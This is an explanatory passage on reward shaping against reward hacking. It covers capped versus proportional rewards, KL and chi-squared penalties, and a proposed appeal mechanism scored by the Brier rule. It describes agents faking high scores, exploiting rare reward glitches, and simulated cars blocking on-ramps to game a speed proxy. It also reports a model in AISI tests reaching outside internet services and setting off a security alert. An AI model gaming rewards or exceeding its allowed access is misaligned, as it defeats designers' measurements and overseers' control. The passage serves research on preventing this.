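| Proportional | 100 | 200 | 100 | No |
| Capped at 100 | 75 | 100 | 25 | Yes |
| Only at 200 | 50 | 200 | 150 | No |
| Proportional, at a quarter of the scale | 25 | 50 | 25 | Yes |

Without the penalty, the agent fakes under all four rules. The cap helps only because it makes the gain from faking smaller than the penalty.

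When a measured score of 200 is really worth 200, capping the reward can only reduce output, but once the agent can fake a high score, the designer has a reason to make high scores less attractive.

The last row of the table raises an awkward question for anyone who favours caps. If a smaller proportional reward also stops the fake, why bend the reward at all? The answer depends on how much the agent has to change in order to do honest work. Suppose it starts out idling, and the penalty is 30 for learning to work and 50 for learning to fake. A proportional reward on a scale $s$ must satisfy two conditions:

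- Work must beat idling, so $100s-30>0$ and $s$ must exceed 0.3.
- Work must beat faking, so $100s-30>200s-50$ and $s$ must be below 0.2.

No scale satisfies both conditions. With the cap, they become $75s>30$ and $75s-30>100s-50$, which any scale between 0.4 and 0.8 satisfies. The cap preserves a strong incentive to work rather than idle, while weakening the incentive to go from work to a suspiciously high score. This is the best argument for a reward that rises quickly and then levels off.

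The reward can't distinguish a real 200 from a fake one, so the cap can discourage both. If the agent discovered an honest way to produce 200 every time, this too would gain only 25 under the cap in the table, less than the penalty of 50.

### Rare and enormous scores

How the designer measures unfamiliarity also matters. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

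For example, suppose the starting model has a $1/t^2$ chance of producing a glitch that scores at least $t$. Each row of the next table describes a trained model that produces such a glitch more often and otherwise behaves like the starting model.

| Score of the glitch | Chance before training | Chance after training | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1.06 |
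| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.0017 |

The gain in reward is the same in each row, but the divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the model behaves normally 99.99% of the time, so its real usefulness hardly changes even though it could earn a much higher reward.

A cap of 100 on each score would reduce the gain in the last row from 100 to at most 0.01. The designer must cap every score, not just the average. Kwa and colleagues warn that flattening the average reward makes things worse, because the model can still use rare glitches to reach a high average. Further reward then brings little benefit, so the model does best by otherwise staying as close as possible to its starting behaviour.

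Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models to see if this danger was real. The scores looked roughly normal for one model on random text and for the other on text from a chatbot, which suggests light tails. A search for text with unusually high scores found nothing a cheating model could use. Producing the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as desired. They doubt that errors are independent in practice and expect that other sources of reward may have heavier tails.

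### Penalising departures instead of bending the reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) changes the penalty rather than the shape of the reward. It replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a rare behaviour becomes common. In all three rows of the glitch table, the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 100, the same as the gain in reward. A penalty proportional to this square root can therefore cancel the gain however rare the glitch is. This penalty would also fail if the scores had infinite variance.

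They also compare how often the agent visits each situation, not only what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, repeated small reductions in insulin doses push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, although each reduction looks harmless by itself. A penalty on the resulting glucose levels reflects this harm, but a penalty on individual doses barely does.

The next table gives true reward, which is better when higher. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

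| Task | Familiar behaviour | Trained on the proxy, no penalty | Trained on the proxy, with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | – |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty for departing from familiar behaviour, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving, and the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. With the penalty, they did not do this, and they achieved more than four fifths of the possible improvement over familiar driving. In the pandemic task, the penalty allowed only about a ninth of the possible improvement, so staying close to familiar behaviour can also prevent most of the gains from a better policy.

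Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each method at the penalty strength that did best under the true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, so the results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

The worst-case training in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also amounts to a penalty for departing from familiar behaviour. If the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under that behaviour, and training raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

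$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. Take $r=0.8$ and $g=1$. The divergence must then be at least 1, and at that minimum the guaranteed improvement is 0.8. At a divergence of 2 it is 0.2, and at 3 it is slightly negative. The agent may move away from familiar behaviour as far as the gain in the proxy requires, but any further movement counts against it.

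This method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five test environments. The comparison favours it because it trains for that worst case. It also remained competitive on true reward.

Neither bound covers an action that never occurs under familiar behaviour. Its true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so a cautious agent must avoid it. A designer who trusts the measure only for familiar behaviour therefore cannot let the agent take unfamiliar actions, whereas Carroll's principal can because the measure stays correct for them.

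### When the best reward is a threshold

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reaches a conclusion that seems to reverse Carroll's. It treats the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer moves first and the language model responds by maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. When the reward must lie between 0 and a limit $B$, the best reward gives $B$ to every response whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The best threshold equals the average value of the model's responses after training with that threshold.

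The running example illustrates this if we treat 0, 100 and 200 as the values of three possible responses to a question. The starting model gives these responses with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and we set $B=2$ and $\beta=1$.

| Reward for values of 0, 100 and 200 | Average value after training |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (no training) | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2 (cap) | 128 |
| 0, 1, 2 (proportional) | 146 |
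| 0, 0, 2 (only at 200) | 161 |

Rewarding the middling response reduces the advantage of the best response, and the designer can't make up for this by raising the top reward above 2. The contract with the lowest guarantee of those compared earlier is therefore the best one here.

The difference is that, under the KL penalty, the follower can only adjust the probabilities of responses that the starting model might already give. If it responds optimally, no response can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as before, which is about 7.4 times here. A fake that the starting model produces once in a thousand attempts therefore stays below 1%, whatever the shape of the reward. At $B/\beta=10$ the factor is about 22,000, so the limit no longer protects against such a fake.

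The theorem also assumes that the learned reward is what the user really wants, so it is about overcoming the starting model's habits, not about faking. In the paper's example, a model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Training on those values gives an average value to the user of 1.23, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 gives 1.69. But with only two answers, tripling the original values would also give 1.69, so the example shows the benefit of a stronger reward rather than a different shape. In experiments, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against every alternative.

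### A direct test

None of these training experiments tests the situation in Carroll's theorem by giving agents a new action and comparing how rewards of different shapes hold up. To do so, a researcher could train copies of one agent on a task with a measured output, each under a different reward rule. Once all the copies had learned to work, the researcher would add a tool that made one new action possible, continue training and record real output by a separate method.

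The table gives the predictions for the running example when the cost of work is negligible. Each cell shows average real output, first without a penalty and then with a penalty of 50 for the new action.

| New action | Proportional | Proportional, quarter scale | Capped at 100 | Only at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 30% chance of 200 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
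| Fake 200 every time | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Real 200 every time | 200 / 200 | 200 / 100 | 200 / 100 | 200 / 200 |

The quarter-scale reward is an essential control because, with the penalty, it gives the same results as the cap. A researcher who compared only the full-scale proportional reward with the cap could mistake an effect of scale for an effect of shape. A researcher looking for an advantage of the cap itself should also start some agents from idling.

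The researcher would need to check that each agent had tried the new action. Otherwise, an agent might keep working only because it had never found the alternative, and the researcher would wrongly credit the reward rule.

### Tasks that cannot be done honestly

No reward shape helps if the agent can't do the task honestly, because every guarantee based on a known action requires that action to be available. During AISI's tests, a faulty setup made one task impossible to complete properly. 茄子 reports that the model kept looking for a solution and ran code that tried to reach internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert.

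One speculative proposal is to let an agent appeal when it thinks a task is broken. The agent would submit evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, and state the probability that its appeal is justified. A checker that uses little compute would settle the easy cases and pass the others to more capable checkers, with a person at the end of the chain.

A linear reward is the wrong choice for getting the agent to state this probability honestly. Suppose the agent believes that its appeal has a 70% chance of being justified. If its penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the result (1 if the appeal is justified, 0 if not), it does best by claiming 100%, which brings an average penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for saying 70%. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the average penalty for claiming 100% is still 0.30, but for saying 70% it is only 0.21. Under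 this squared penalty, known as the Brier score, the agent always does best by stating the probability it believes.

An agent could still avoid the penalty by never appealing. The proposal therefore includes asking for the probability at random moments, planting some tasks known to be impossible, and penalising agents that don't object to them. However, an agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and object only to those.
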